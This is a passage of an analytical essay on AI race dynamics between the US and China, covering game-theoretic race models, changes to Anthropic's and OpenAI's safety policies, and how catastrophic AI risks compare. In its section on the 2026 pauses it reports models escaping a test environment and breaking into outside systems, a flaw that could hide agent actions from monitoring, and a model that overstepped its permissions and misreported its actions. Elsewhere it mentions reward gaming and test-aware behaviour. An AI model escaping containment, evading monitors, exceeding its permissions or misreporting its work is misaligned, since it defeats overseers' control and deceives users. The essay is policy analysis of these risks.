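| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| With a costlier race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| With a smaller prize as well | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Race if the rival races, otherwise either |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Do the same as the rival |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 0 | −1 | Do the opposite of the rival |
| No dilemma | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

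The philosophers first lower the payoff of a joint race from 2 to 1, to allow for the risk of catastrophe. A joint race is now worse for both countries, but each still does better by racing, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. An argument that a race would be dangerous is therefore not enough to show that a country should stay out of one.

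They then lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because even the winner might not gain a decisive strategic advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But it is still as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival would race.

In a stag hunt, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a deer together only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. A country might be in this position if racing alone brought it a small advantage and a serious risk of losing control of its AI. With the payoffs in the table, it should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections and promises can then prevent a race by raising that estimate.

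The race is a game of chicken if racing together is worse for each country than holding back alone, just as two drivers speeding towards each other would each rather swerve than crash. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave this possibility open, since human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. With the payoffs in the table, a country in chicken should race if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back. A Chinese promise of restraint would therefore be a reason for the United States to race in chicken, whereas it would be a reason to hold back in a stag hunt. Each side in chicken also gains by convincing the other that it will race no matter what, so both may make early, public commitments to race.

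Nobody has measured these payoffs, and the two countries may not rank the outcomes the same way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) works out which game two states would be in from four factors: the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and how uncertain they are that superintelligence is possible. In its model, both states race when they are nearly level and do not fear catastrophe enough. If they fear it more, they may both pause, or they may be in a stag hunt. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

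A simplified version of the model shows why the gap matters. Let a safe victory be worth 1, a rival's victory 0 and a catastrophe −C, and suppose a racer that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. A state that is level with a paused rival might raise its chance of winning from 50% to 80% by racing. Racing is then worth 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is more than the 0.5 from pausing if C is below 1.5. A state far ahead might raise its chance only from 90% to 95%. Racing is then worth at most 0.81, compared with 0.9 for pausing, so the state should pause even if it considers a catastrophe no worse than a rival's victory.

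The 15% is Roussel and colleagues' own figure. They base it on surveys of AI researchers that covered AI in general, not the added danger of a race. They also assume that pausing removes the risk completely. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

### Luck and secrecy

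In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. The race's decisiveness, m, is how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 10.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a corner is more likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also alters the earlier result on information. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities when m is below about 6, and secrecy is safer only when m is higher. Below that threshold, luck gives nearly level rivals less reason to cut corners, and states that know they are far behind don't try to catch up recklessly.

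AI could be on either side of that line. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is a new version of an existing one. Much of today's frontier AI fits that description, since companies improve it partly by using more chips. But nobody knows whether the same methods will lead to superintelligence, and a race that depends on an unknown breakthrough would be less decisive.

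Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. Once the American government could forecast when it would have a bomb, it spent heavily and took more risks. It went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that such an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The example is imperfect, because physicists had by then calculated that ignition was very unlikely, and Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

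Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state takes less care, because its own precautions protect it less. This version probably describes AI better, since a company in second place can also lose control of a system. They also find that when one state worries less about a disaster, as they think autocracies may, the other state takes more risks too.

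### Laggards with a chance of winning

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) explain in *Safety Not Guaranteed* why a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. They compare it to a footrace, where two runners who are level near the finish might both run fairly, while one who is slightly behind might cut across the grass. In their model, states learn more about a risky technology over time. At any moment a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker one that it understands better, or wait.

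If enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to win, the laggard deploys it before learning how to make it safe. Catching up lowers the risk, because the laggard can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning, it waits to deploy. In these cases, a close race is usually more dangerous, and the risk is often lowest when the laggard is so far behind that it gives up.

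China might be at the dangerous distance. Its best models are less than a year behind America's, close enough that a gamble could work, and its leaders might take one if they came to fear American dominance as much as many Americans fear Chinese dominance. There is little sign that they do. But a policy that kept China eight months behind while convincing its leaders that losing would be fatal would create the conditions that most worry Stafford et al.

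They also find that safety research can backfire. In one example, enmity is low and each use of the most powerful version has more than a 20% chance of causing a disaster, so neither state uses that version before fully mastering the technology. If researchers cut that chance to 16%, both states use it immediately and the total risk goes up. Further improvements reduce the total risk. At higher enmity, safety research is more likely to help, because the states would have used the dangerous version anyway.

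Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps but raised their risk of a setback. The researchers attribute unsafe play to early habits, reactions to the opponent and fear of falling behind, not only to a taste for risk. However, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test how people behave when their carelessness endangers everyone.

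### Races in which each side can respond

Unlike the teams in the 2013 model, real developers can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this. In the model, safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm's capabilities can grow at full speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

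If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety knowledge without a government forcing them to. A firm that gets ahead eventually pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. When the risk is intermediate, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

However, self-interest alone leads to a poor standard of safety. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year in a race and by 10% a year at the safe pace. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the firms benefit from joint restraint only if racing carries a risk of disaster above roughly 10% a year. Everyone else would want them to slow down at a much lower risk. In their model, restraint becomes easier if firms also care about the harm to others.

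Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. If a firm can hide its best AI for some time before deploying it, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing less about rivals could be safer, but teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot change speed later if a rival pulls ahead. Information about a rival is more useful when each side can speed up in response to the other.

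Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. But the firms in their model lose profits gradually as they fall behind, and a firm that pauses can always start again. A government that expects a winning rival to dominate it permanently has much more to lose by waiting, so restraint would probably be harder between countries than between these firms.

### Whether a leader can afford to slow down

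These models can be used to argue for a larger American lead. In the 2013 model, a leader that everyone knows to be ahead becomes safer as its lead grows. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that is far ahead can pause, but one that is level with its rival cannot. If the United States gave up its lead, it might create the close race that makes both sides careless.

A lead also gives the leader time to work on safety. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead, roughly CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek V4's lag, and safety knowledge advances half as fast as AI does at full speed. The leader can pause for eight months before its rival catches up, and in that time safety knowledge advances as far as AI would in four months. The lead is therefore large enough if the leader's AI was no more than four months beyond what was safe when the pause began.

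The effect of a lead on safety depends on how the leader gets it. If the leader gains two more months by developing faster, its AI also moves two months further beyond what is safe. Safety research needs four months to make that up, and the extra lead provides only two. If the leader gains the same two months by slowing its rival, for example through export controls or better protection against theft, its own AI is no further beyond what is safe. On these assumptions, staying ahead can reduce the risk, but developing as fast as possible to stay ahead increases it.

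Advocates of speed can reject the assumption that safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If more capable AI made safety research much faster, two months of extra progress might produce more than two months' worth of safety knowledge. Nobody knows whether more capable AI would have this effect, and it would also have to help with safety more than it helped developers build the next, more dangerous system.

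The leader's rivals may also include companies in its own country. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's lead over the runner-up limits how careful it can be, whichever country the runner-up is in. If two American companies are level, an eight-month lead over China does not allow either to be more careful. A national lead makes them safer only if they agree to slow down together or the government forces them to.

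Widening the lead can also make the laggard more hostile. In the 2013 model, only the laggard's enmity limits the leader's safety, because the laggard decides whether to gamble. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while the laggard's enmity grows from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader's safety stays at 0.5. If enmity grows to 0.75, safety falls to 0.4. The United States could therefore gain some safety by making its victory less frightening to China. *The IAEA Solution* models one way to do this, a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Whether such a pact works depends partly on the size of the lead.

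None of these models includes a preventive attack, which becomes more tempting as a rival's lead grows. A lead large enough to make accidents unlikely could therefore make war more likely. The models also assume that the leading side knows how dangerous its AI is. A government that considers the danger a hoax has no reason to use even a large lead to make its AI safer.

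## How competition has affected safety decisions in practice

If the models are right, AI companies should take fewer precautions when a close rival might overtake them, and more when they are far ahead or trust their rivals to be careful. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about their safety decisions to check this roughly. Whether the companies have a Chinese or an American rival in mind also matters, because an agreement with Beijing would not stop two companies in San Francisco from competing.

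### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require, and Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protecting models against theft by hostile states is now only a recommendation for the industry.

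Anthropic's main explanation is a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

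Anthropic's new rules closely resemble the results of the race models. The company promises to delay a highly capable AI model, roughly one that could do the work of a large, top-tier research team, in two situations. The first is when Anthropic clearly leads and no competitor will soon have such a model, though the promise ends if Anthropic loses that lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has shown that it can contain the risk, in which case Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are as good. Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against careless rivals, which is the most dangerous situation in the race models.

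The change is smaller than it looks because the old promise already allowed exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, says that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and weaken them if competitors did less, but now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

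Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. Even so, they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking its public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. But Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and it promised to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and kept an appendix on competitors.

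Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to a political climate hostile to regulation and to thresholds that were hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests for knowledge useful in making biological weapons, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high either. Some future safeguards also looked too difficult for one company alone, and RAND had judged the highest level of security "currently not possible".

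Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives design flaws in Anthropic's old policy as the main motive for rewriting it. He led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models against state-backed attackers once the models reached capabilities that its leaders thought reasonably likely within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without a pause, potentially of years, or a comparable sacrifice. He thinks such a pause might make sense if other developers could be relied on to pause too, but he doesn't find that plausible.

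Anthropic refers to "AI developers" in general and does not blame China for the change. A three-month pause would probably have left Anthropic ahead of Chinese companies, so it would mostly have helped OpenAI and Google. A pause of several years would have let Chinese companies overtake Anthropic as well.

### OpenAI's clause about riskier rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical capability, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model.

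One clause lets OpenAI relax these requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

This is reasonable for some kinds of misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one model, restricting a similar one prevents less harm. The argument is poor for loss of control, because a second system that escapes human control is an additional danger. If every careful company had such a clause, the least careful developer would determine how far all of them could lower their standards.

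The clause applies to developers in any country. A Chinese company could trigger it by publishing a dangerous model's weights, which nobody could then withdraw. But American companies usually reach a given capability first, so an American rival would normally be able to trigger it sooner. In 2026, however, OpenAI's public decisions moved towards stricter safeguards.

### The China argument against regulation

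China comes up much more often in disputes over regulation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, which brought new calls for deregulation. That March, OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws, arguing that the laws could undermine America's lead.

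Congress then considered stopping states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters argued that differing state laws would help China, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. California passed its AI safety law, SB 53, that September. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, again citing the race, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

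The argument therefore did not prevent regulation, though it may have helped keep it weak. SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose their plans and report serious incidents, and it does not let the state stop a dangerous release. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Some opponents had warned that the bill would help China, but he said he vetoed it because it regulated models by their size and cost, even when people used them for low-risk tasks. His explanation does not show how much the China argument influenced him.

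In 2026 the Trump administration used competition with China mainly as an argument against binding rules. The conservative news site RedState reports in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) that Trump resisted a slowdown because China would benefit, and adds that Washington can write rules for American companies but not for Beijing. Yet his administration had set up a voluntary process for companies to submit powerful models for government review before release. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that the White House also directed AI companies to secure their systems after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on outside websites, including some US government sites.

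On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord covers several rivals, each of which could fall behind the others if it slowed down alone. But it has no legal force, so a company that expects the others to ignore it still has the same reason to hurry.

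### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident led to several decisions to slow down, four of which OpenAI announced within eight weeks.

| Announced | What OpenAI held back | Main reason it gave | What had happened by December |
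|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | The model might have Critical cyber capabilities | OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September |
| 18 August | Part of its frontier training | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's cyber capabilities | The pause lasted two weeks, and the largest planned run went ahead on 28 August |
| 25 September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | A model in training had reached the internet | Training resumed on 1 October |
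| 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model overstepped its permissions and misreported its actions | On 18 November OpenAI was still holding it back |

None of these reasons concerns a competitor. The first decision also shows that a written policy can work in a competitive market. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow down until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did so and released the model less than four weeks later. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety in August.

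The September pause followed an incident on the 20th, when a model that OpenAI was training offline got around its restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. During the pause, OpenAI used AI agents to search its research systems for ways out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection.

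The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's claim that none of the routes was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, although it considers access useful for teaching them to browse. It has accepted this continuing disadvantage at least until it trusts its safeguards more.

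Outsiders have only partly checked this work. The research groups METR and Redwood Research found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes.

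GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users false accounts of what it had done. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted a model that kept working when a task became difficult, but that such a model may also keep going when it should stop. The new version was less "lazy" than the old one but worse at staying within its instructions.

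Anthropic also slowed down, saying on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Half a year earlier, it had dropped its promise to pause. Employees also pressed for caution through warnings, resignations and a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". AI companies compete for researchers as well as customers, so being careful can sometimes help a company compete.

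Both companies did more than fix the immediate fault and carry on, as they would have in a simple race to the bottom. But they sacrificed fairly little by being cautious. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly a tenth of an eight-month lead over China. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also made commercial sense, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its authority and lies about it. And OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, where the model might still speed up research.

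The pauses also depended on OpenAI's own judgement. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for the decision but objects that no private company should be making it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* has since called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's new requirements slow down releases. Those requirements are stricter than before, but OpenAI can still change them.

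### Why the cause is hard to identify

It is hard to tell whether competition caused a particular safety failure, because nobody can observe the same company without competitors. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had removed the models' usual guardrails because it expected the test environment to contain them, and a software flaw let them out. Its engineers may have been too rushed to look for such flaws, but engineers at a monopoly also make mistakes, and managers anywhere can trust a security system too much. OpenAI found many more weaknesses once it made the search a priority, so it could probably have found some of them earlier. This suggests that its priorities were poor, whether or not competition was the reason.

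The pauses are just as hard to explain. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company with that shortage gives up less by pausing training, because it can use the chips to serve customers. OpenAI also told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, so it had reason to fear lawsuits and lost business. Some of its caution might have come from these pressures, even if its managers cared little about loss of control.

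Companies' public statements can understate or overstate the effect of competition. Companies announce pauses but rarely announce that they cut a test short, so their published decisions probably make them look more careful than they are. But a company that can't meet its own standards may blame its competitors. Records of how long each company tests its models would be better evidence. If a company usually tested for six weeks but tested similar models for only three whenever a rival was about to launch, competition would be the likely cause. Companies do not publish such records, but outside auditors could collect them.

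Anthropic's policy is still fairly good evidence that competition makes companies unwilling to accept a long or costly pause alone, because both the company and Karnofsky say so while also giving other reasons for the rewrite. The pauses, however, are good evidence that it does not prevent shorter ones. Altman's plans fit this pattern. Siddiqui writes that in September Altman told employees he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, but that agreement could be difficult to reach. He had not needed his rivals' agreement for the two-week pause in August.

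### What an end to the rivalry with China would change

Even if the United States and China ended their rivalry, OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete for customers, investors and staff. An agreement with China would therefore remove very little of the pressure against pausing for a few weeks or months. It would matter much more for a pause of a year or longer, like the one Karnofsky thought the old policy might require, because Chinese developers would otherwise have time to overtake American ones.

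An end to the rivalry would directly remove only a small part of the pressure visible in 2026. Its larger effect would probably be on regulation, because fear of helping China is one of Trump's main arguments against binding limits. Binding federal limits could slow all American developers together, which no company can do alone, so the pressure could fall much further if Congress passed them. But Congress might not, since opponents could still argue that regulation is expensive, comes too early or protects large companies from small ones.

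## Whether losing the race outranks the other risks

Premise 4 is that the other risks of AI are smaller than the risk of Chinese dominance. People can mean at least three things when they call a risk "dominant", and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

### Three meanings of a dominant risk

The largest risk is the one with the greatest expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. Andreessen's phrase "the single greatest risk" most naturally means this. An overriding risk is one that a government should act against even when doing so makes another risk worse. Officials who waive a safety test because China might get ahead are treating a Chinese victory as an overriding risk. The most tractable risk is the one that an extra dollar or hour of work would reduce most.

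The largest risk may not be the easiest to reduce. Suppose Chinese dominance carries an expected harm of 20 and losing control of AI an expected harm of 10. American companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so another billion spent on staying ahead might reduce the expected harm from Chinese dominance by only 0.1. Safety research has a far smaller budget, and another billion there might reduce the expected harm from losing control by 1, ten times as much.

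A risk can also take priority without being the largest. Aschenbrenner puts an American lead first, although he also fears uncontrolled superintelligence. Someone else might think loss of control is unlikely overall but still refuse to release a system that has failed its safety tests, whatever China is doing. Winning with AI that nobody can control has no value, and the danger of losing control is much higher than average for that system.

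### How the US government ranks its threats

In its March 2026 annual report to Congress on threats to national security, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) named six top concerns for the American homeland: organized crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. The list is not numbered, and it does not include AI, although rivalry with China over AI could count as competition between major powers.

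The agencies discuss AI in a separate chapter on technology. They call China the most capable competitor, say it aims to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030, and think leading gives America a "first-mover advantage". They also call it "essential" that humans keep control of AI. They do not say whether losing the lead or losing control is the greater worry.

Tulsi Gabbard (2026), then the Director of National Intelligence, told senators that the report followed the order of priorities in the president's National Security Strategy, so the order of its chapters reflects policy more than an estimate of harm. She did rank threats to the world's space systems, calling a Russian nuclear weapon for use against satellites the greatest single one. She did not rank AI in this way, but she warned of machines that might "autonomously violate the interests of the American people". The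 headline of Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) makes a stronger claim than the article itself, which describes AI as a "major subtheme".

The report is also a poor test of premise 4 because it looks mainly at the coming year. Fentanyl and other synthetic opioids killed more than 38,000 Americans in the 12 months to September 2025, so drugs belong near the top of any one-year list. A superintelligence that might arrive in 2030 belongs lower on such a list, even if it would be far more dangerous.

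In its *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), the White House ranks border security above the AI race, calling it "the primary element of national security." AI comes under the last of five core foreign policy interests, that American technology and standards "drive the world forward". The White House makes deterring a war over Taiwan a priority. It also argues that economic and technological preeminence is the surest way to prevent a large war in the long term, which makes a lead in AI partly a means of keeping the peace. The document does not mention losing control of AI.

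In the same strategy, the White House rejects "global domination" as an American goal and promises to prevent other countries from achieving it. Four months earlier, Trump had called for unchallenged technological dominance. These statements can both be sincere if technological dominance does not bring dominance over other countries. But under premise 2 it does, so Chinese officials who accept that premise have little reason to be reassured by the White House's rejection of global domination.

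A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, objects that the strategy treats relations with China in "almost exclusively economic terms" although Beijing does not. It adds that a crisis over Taiwan could soon make military rivalry central to American policy again. The official rankings may therefore change quickly. For now, politicians who say that falling behind in AI is the country's main security risk can't cite either document as proof.

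### The risks that compete for first place

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. They describe five such risks from AI:

1. Misaligned AGI takes power from humans.
2. Someone uses an obedient AGI to dominate the world.
3. A country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
4. A series of smaller disruptions weakens society until it collapses.
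5. People gradually hand over so much to AI systems that they lose control, although each system does what its users ask.

Chinese dominance is one way an obedient AGI could be misused, and a takeover by an American president, general or chief executive would be another. Andreessen's claim is therefore true only if China is a greater danger than anyone else who might misuse AGI, and a greater danger than the other four risks.

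Even if Chinese dominance is the largest single risk, the other risks may matter more in combination. Suppose Chinese dominance has an 8% chance of happening, the other four risks on the list have a 3% chance each, and all five are equally bad. If the other four are independent, there is about an 11% chance that at least one of them happens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that ruling out one risk can make another more likely. If AI turns out to be easy to control, for example, a takeover by misaligned AI becomes less likely, but dictatorship becomes more likely because a dictator's AI will also do what he wants.

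Expert opinion on loss of control is divided. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. This is not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because a system that seeks power may not get it. They also quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that AI poses a large risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, or that it poses no such risk.

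In his a16z essay, Andreessen argues that AI has no goals and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". Rendall and colleagues reply that a dangerous system need not be conscious or hostile. Developers train AI to pursue complicated aims, and a system can pursue almost any aim better if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. Andreessen also complains that nobody offers anything to test, but researchers have since found models that knowingly break rules to earn a reward, and models that behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in 2026. None of this proves that a superintelligence would seize power, but it is a good reason to reject the toaster comparison.

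Misuse by criminals and terrorists is already happening, mostly on a much smaller scale than a war between great powers. Gabbard told the Senate about a group that used an AI tool in August 2025 to steal data and extort money from governments, health services, emergency services and religious institutions. The worst case is a new biological weapon, which could kill as many people as a great-power war. An American lead does little to prevent misuse, because criminals can use American models. A Chinese lead could make misuse worse if Chinese companies published the most capable models with weak safeguards.

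The United States and China could go to war without a breakthrough in AI, and both already have the weapons to kill tens of millions of people. Gabbard said that China was developing the ability to seize Taiwan by force but would probably prefer to gain it without fighting. AI could also create new ways for a war to start. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how swarms of small autonomous drones could do serious damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, until the country under attack feels it has to respond with force. They also cite a 2024 study in which language models showed worrying tendencies towards nuclear escalation, although those models are now old.

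War and defeat are hard to rank because they overlap. If China used better AI to win a war over Taiwan, the United States would suffer both. American efforts to avoid defeat can also make war more likely. The intelligence agencies think Chinese officials probably fear that the planned American missile shield, Golden Dome, will make the United States more willing to use force in a crisis. An American drive for dominance in AI could frighten them for the same reason.

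Advocates of racing discuss concentration of power at home less than any other risk. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also lead to a dictatorship in the United States. Courts and elections offer some protection, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race gives governments and companies a reason to keep their research secret, and the public cannot control research it does not know about.

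Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities of all these risks, so nobody can show which is the largest. But Chinese dominance depends on more conditions than loss of control does. China would have to overtake the United States, keep its lead, and keep control of its AI. Loss of control could happen whichever country was ahead. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to control and that a small lead will quickly grow can reasonably rank Chinese dominance first, but doubt about either assumption is a good reason not to.

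### The case that a race brings three dangers

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues presented the dangers of racing as a single argument. The United States could lose, since at most one country can win. The race could lead to war, possibly nuclear, because each side would fear a sudden shift in power. Or both countries could lose control of the AI they built, which would be the worst outcome because even the winner would not survive as a free country, if it survived at all.

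Hendrycks and his co-authors recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warned that officials might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of AI if they thought falling behind was just as bad. The danger grows when several governments think this way. If two countries each run an independent 10% risk of causing a disaster that would harm both, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%.

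Even careful developers may disagree about what is safe. If ten laboratories consider building the same system and nine decide it is too dangerous, the tenth may still build it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The outcome depends on the most optimistic judgement, which is often the most mistaken. A race makes the problem worse because it gives the nine cautious laboratories a reason to hurry too.

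James Fearon objects that it is hard to say anything useful about superintelligence because, by definition, nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. Before modern medicine, people could hardly have conceived of viruses, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the risk entirely, though it does not help estimate its size.

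The danger of defeat is the weakest part of the case against racing. The United States could also lose if it held back, and would probably be more likely to. The risk of losing is a reason not to race only if racing would provoke China into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of, and nobody can be sure how Beijing would react.

Advocates of racing can use this weakness in their best reply, which is that if the United States holds back and China does not, all three dangers remain and Americans have less influence over them. The most advanced systems would then be in Chinese laboratories, where American regulators could neither test nor stop them. If the United States leads, it can use part of its lead for safety work, as Aschenbrenner proposes, and then persuade other countries to accept common rules.

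Rendall and colleagues question whether Aschenbrenner's plan would work. China would have to refrain from attacking while America pulls ahead, and then either accept American rules or be weak enough for America to disarm it with tolerable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign of this in the Trump administration, which early in 2025 tried to dismiss all federal employees still on probation, including most of those working on AI. The accord that Trump signed with AI companies in September 2026 does not commit him to using up any of America's lead.

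The plan also relies on technical research to remove most of the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that solving alignment would directly remove only the first of their five risks. Reducing the others also requires laws, treaties and institutions, and legislatures can't work ten times faster just because AI does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI could help a little, since there is evidence that language models can improve political discussion. But a lead of a few months is probably too short to negotiate a treaty or pass a major law.

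The advocates' reply is therefore strongest if China is already racing and would ignore American restraint. It is much weaker if China is mainly trying to use AI across its economy, which the evidence from 2026 suggests.

### Racing and restraint compared

A simple sum shows how these judgements fit together. All the figures are invented for illustration. Let d be the chance of a catastrophe, which destroys everything of value whoever is ahead, and let p be the chance that the United States leads. Let e be enmity, as in the race models, so that 1 means a Chinese lead would be as bad as a catastrophe. Then

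value = (1 − d) × (1 − e × (1 − p)).

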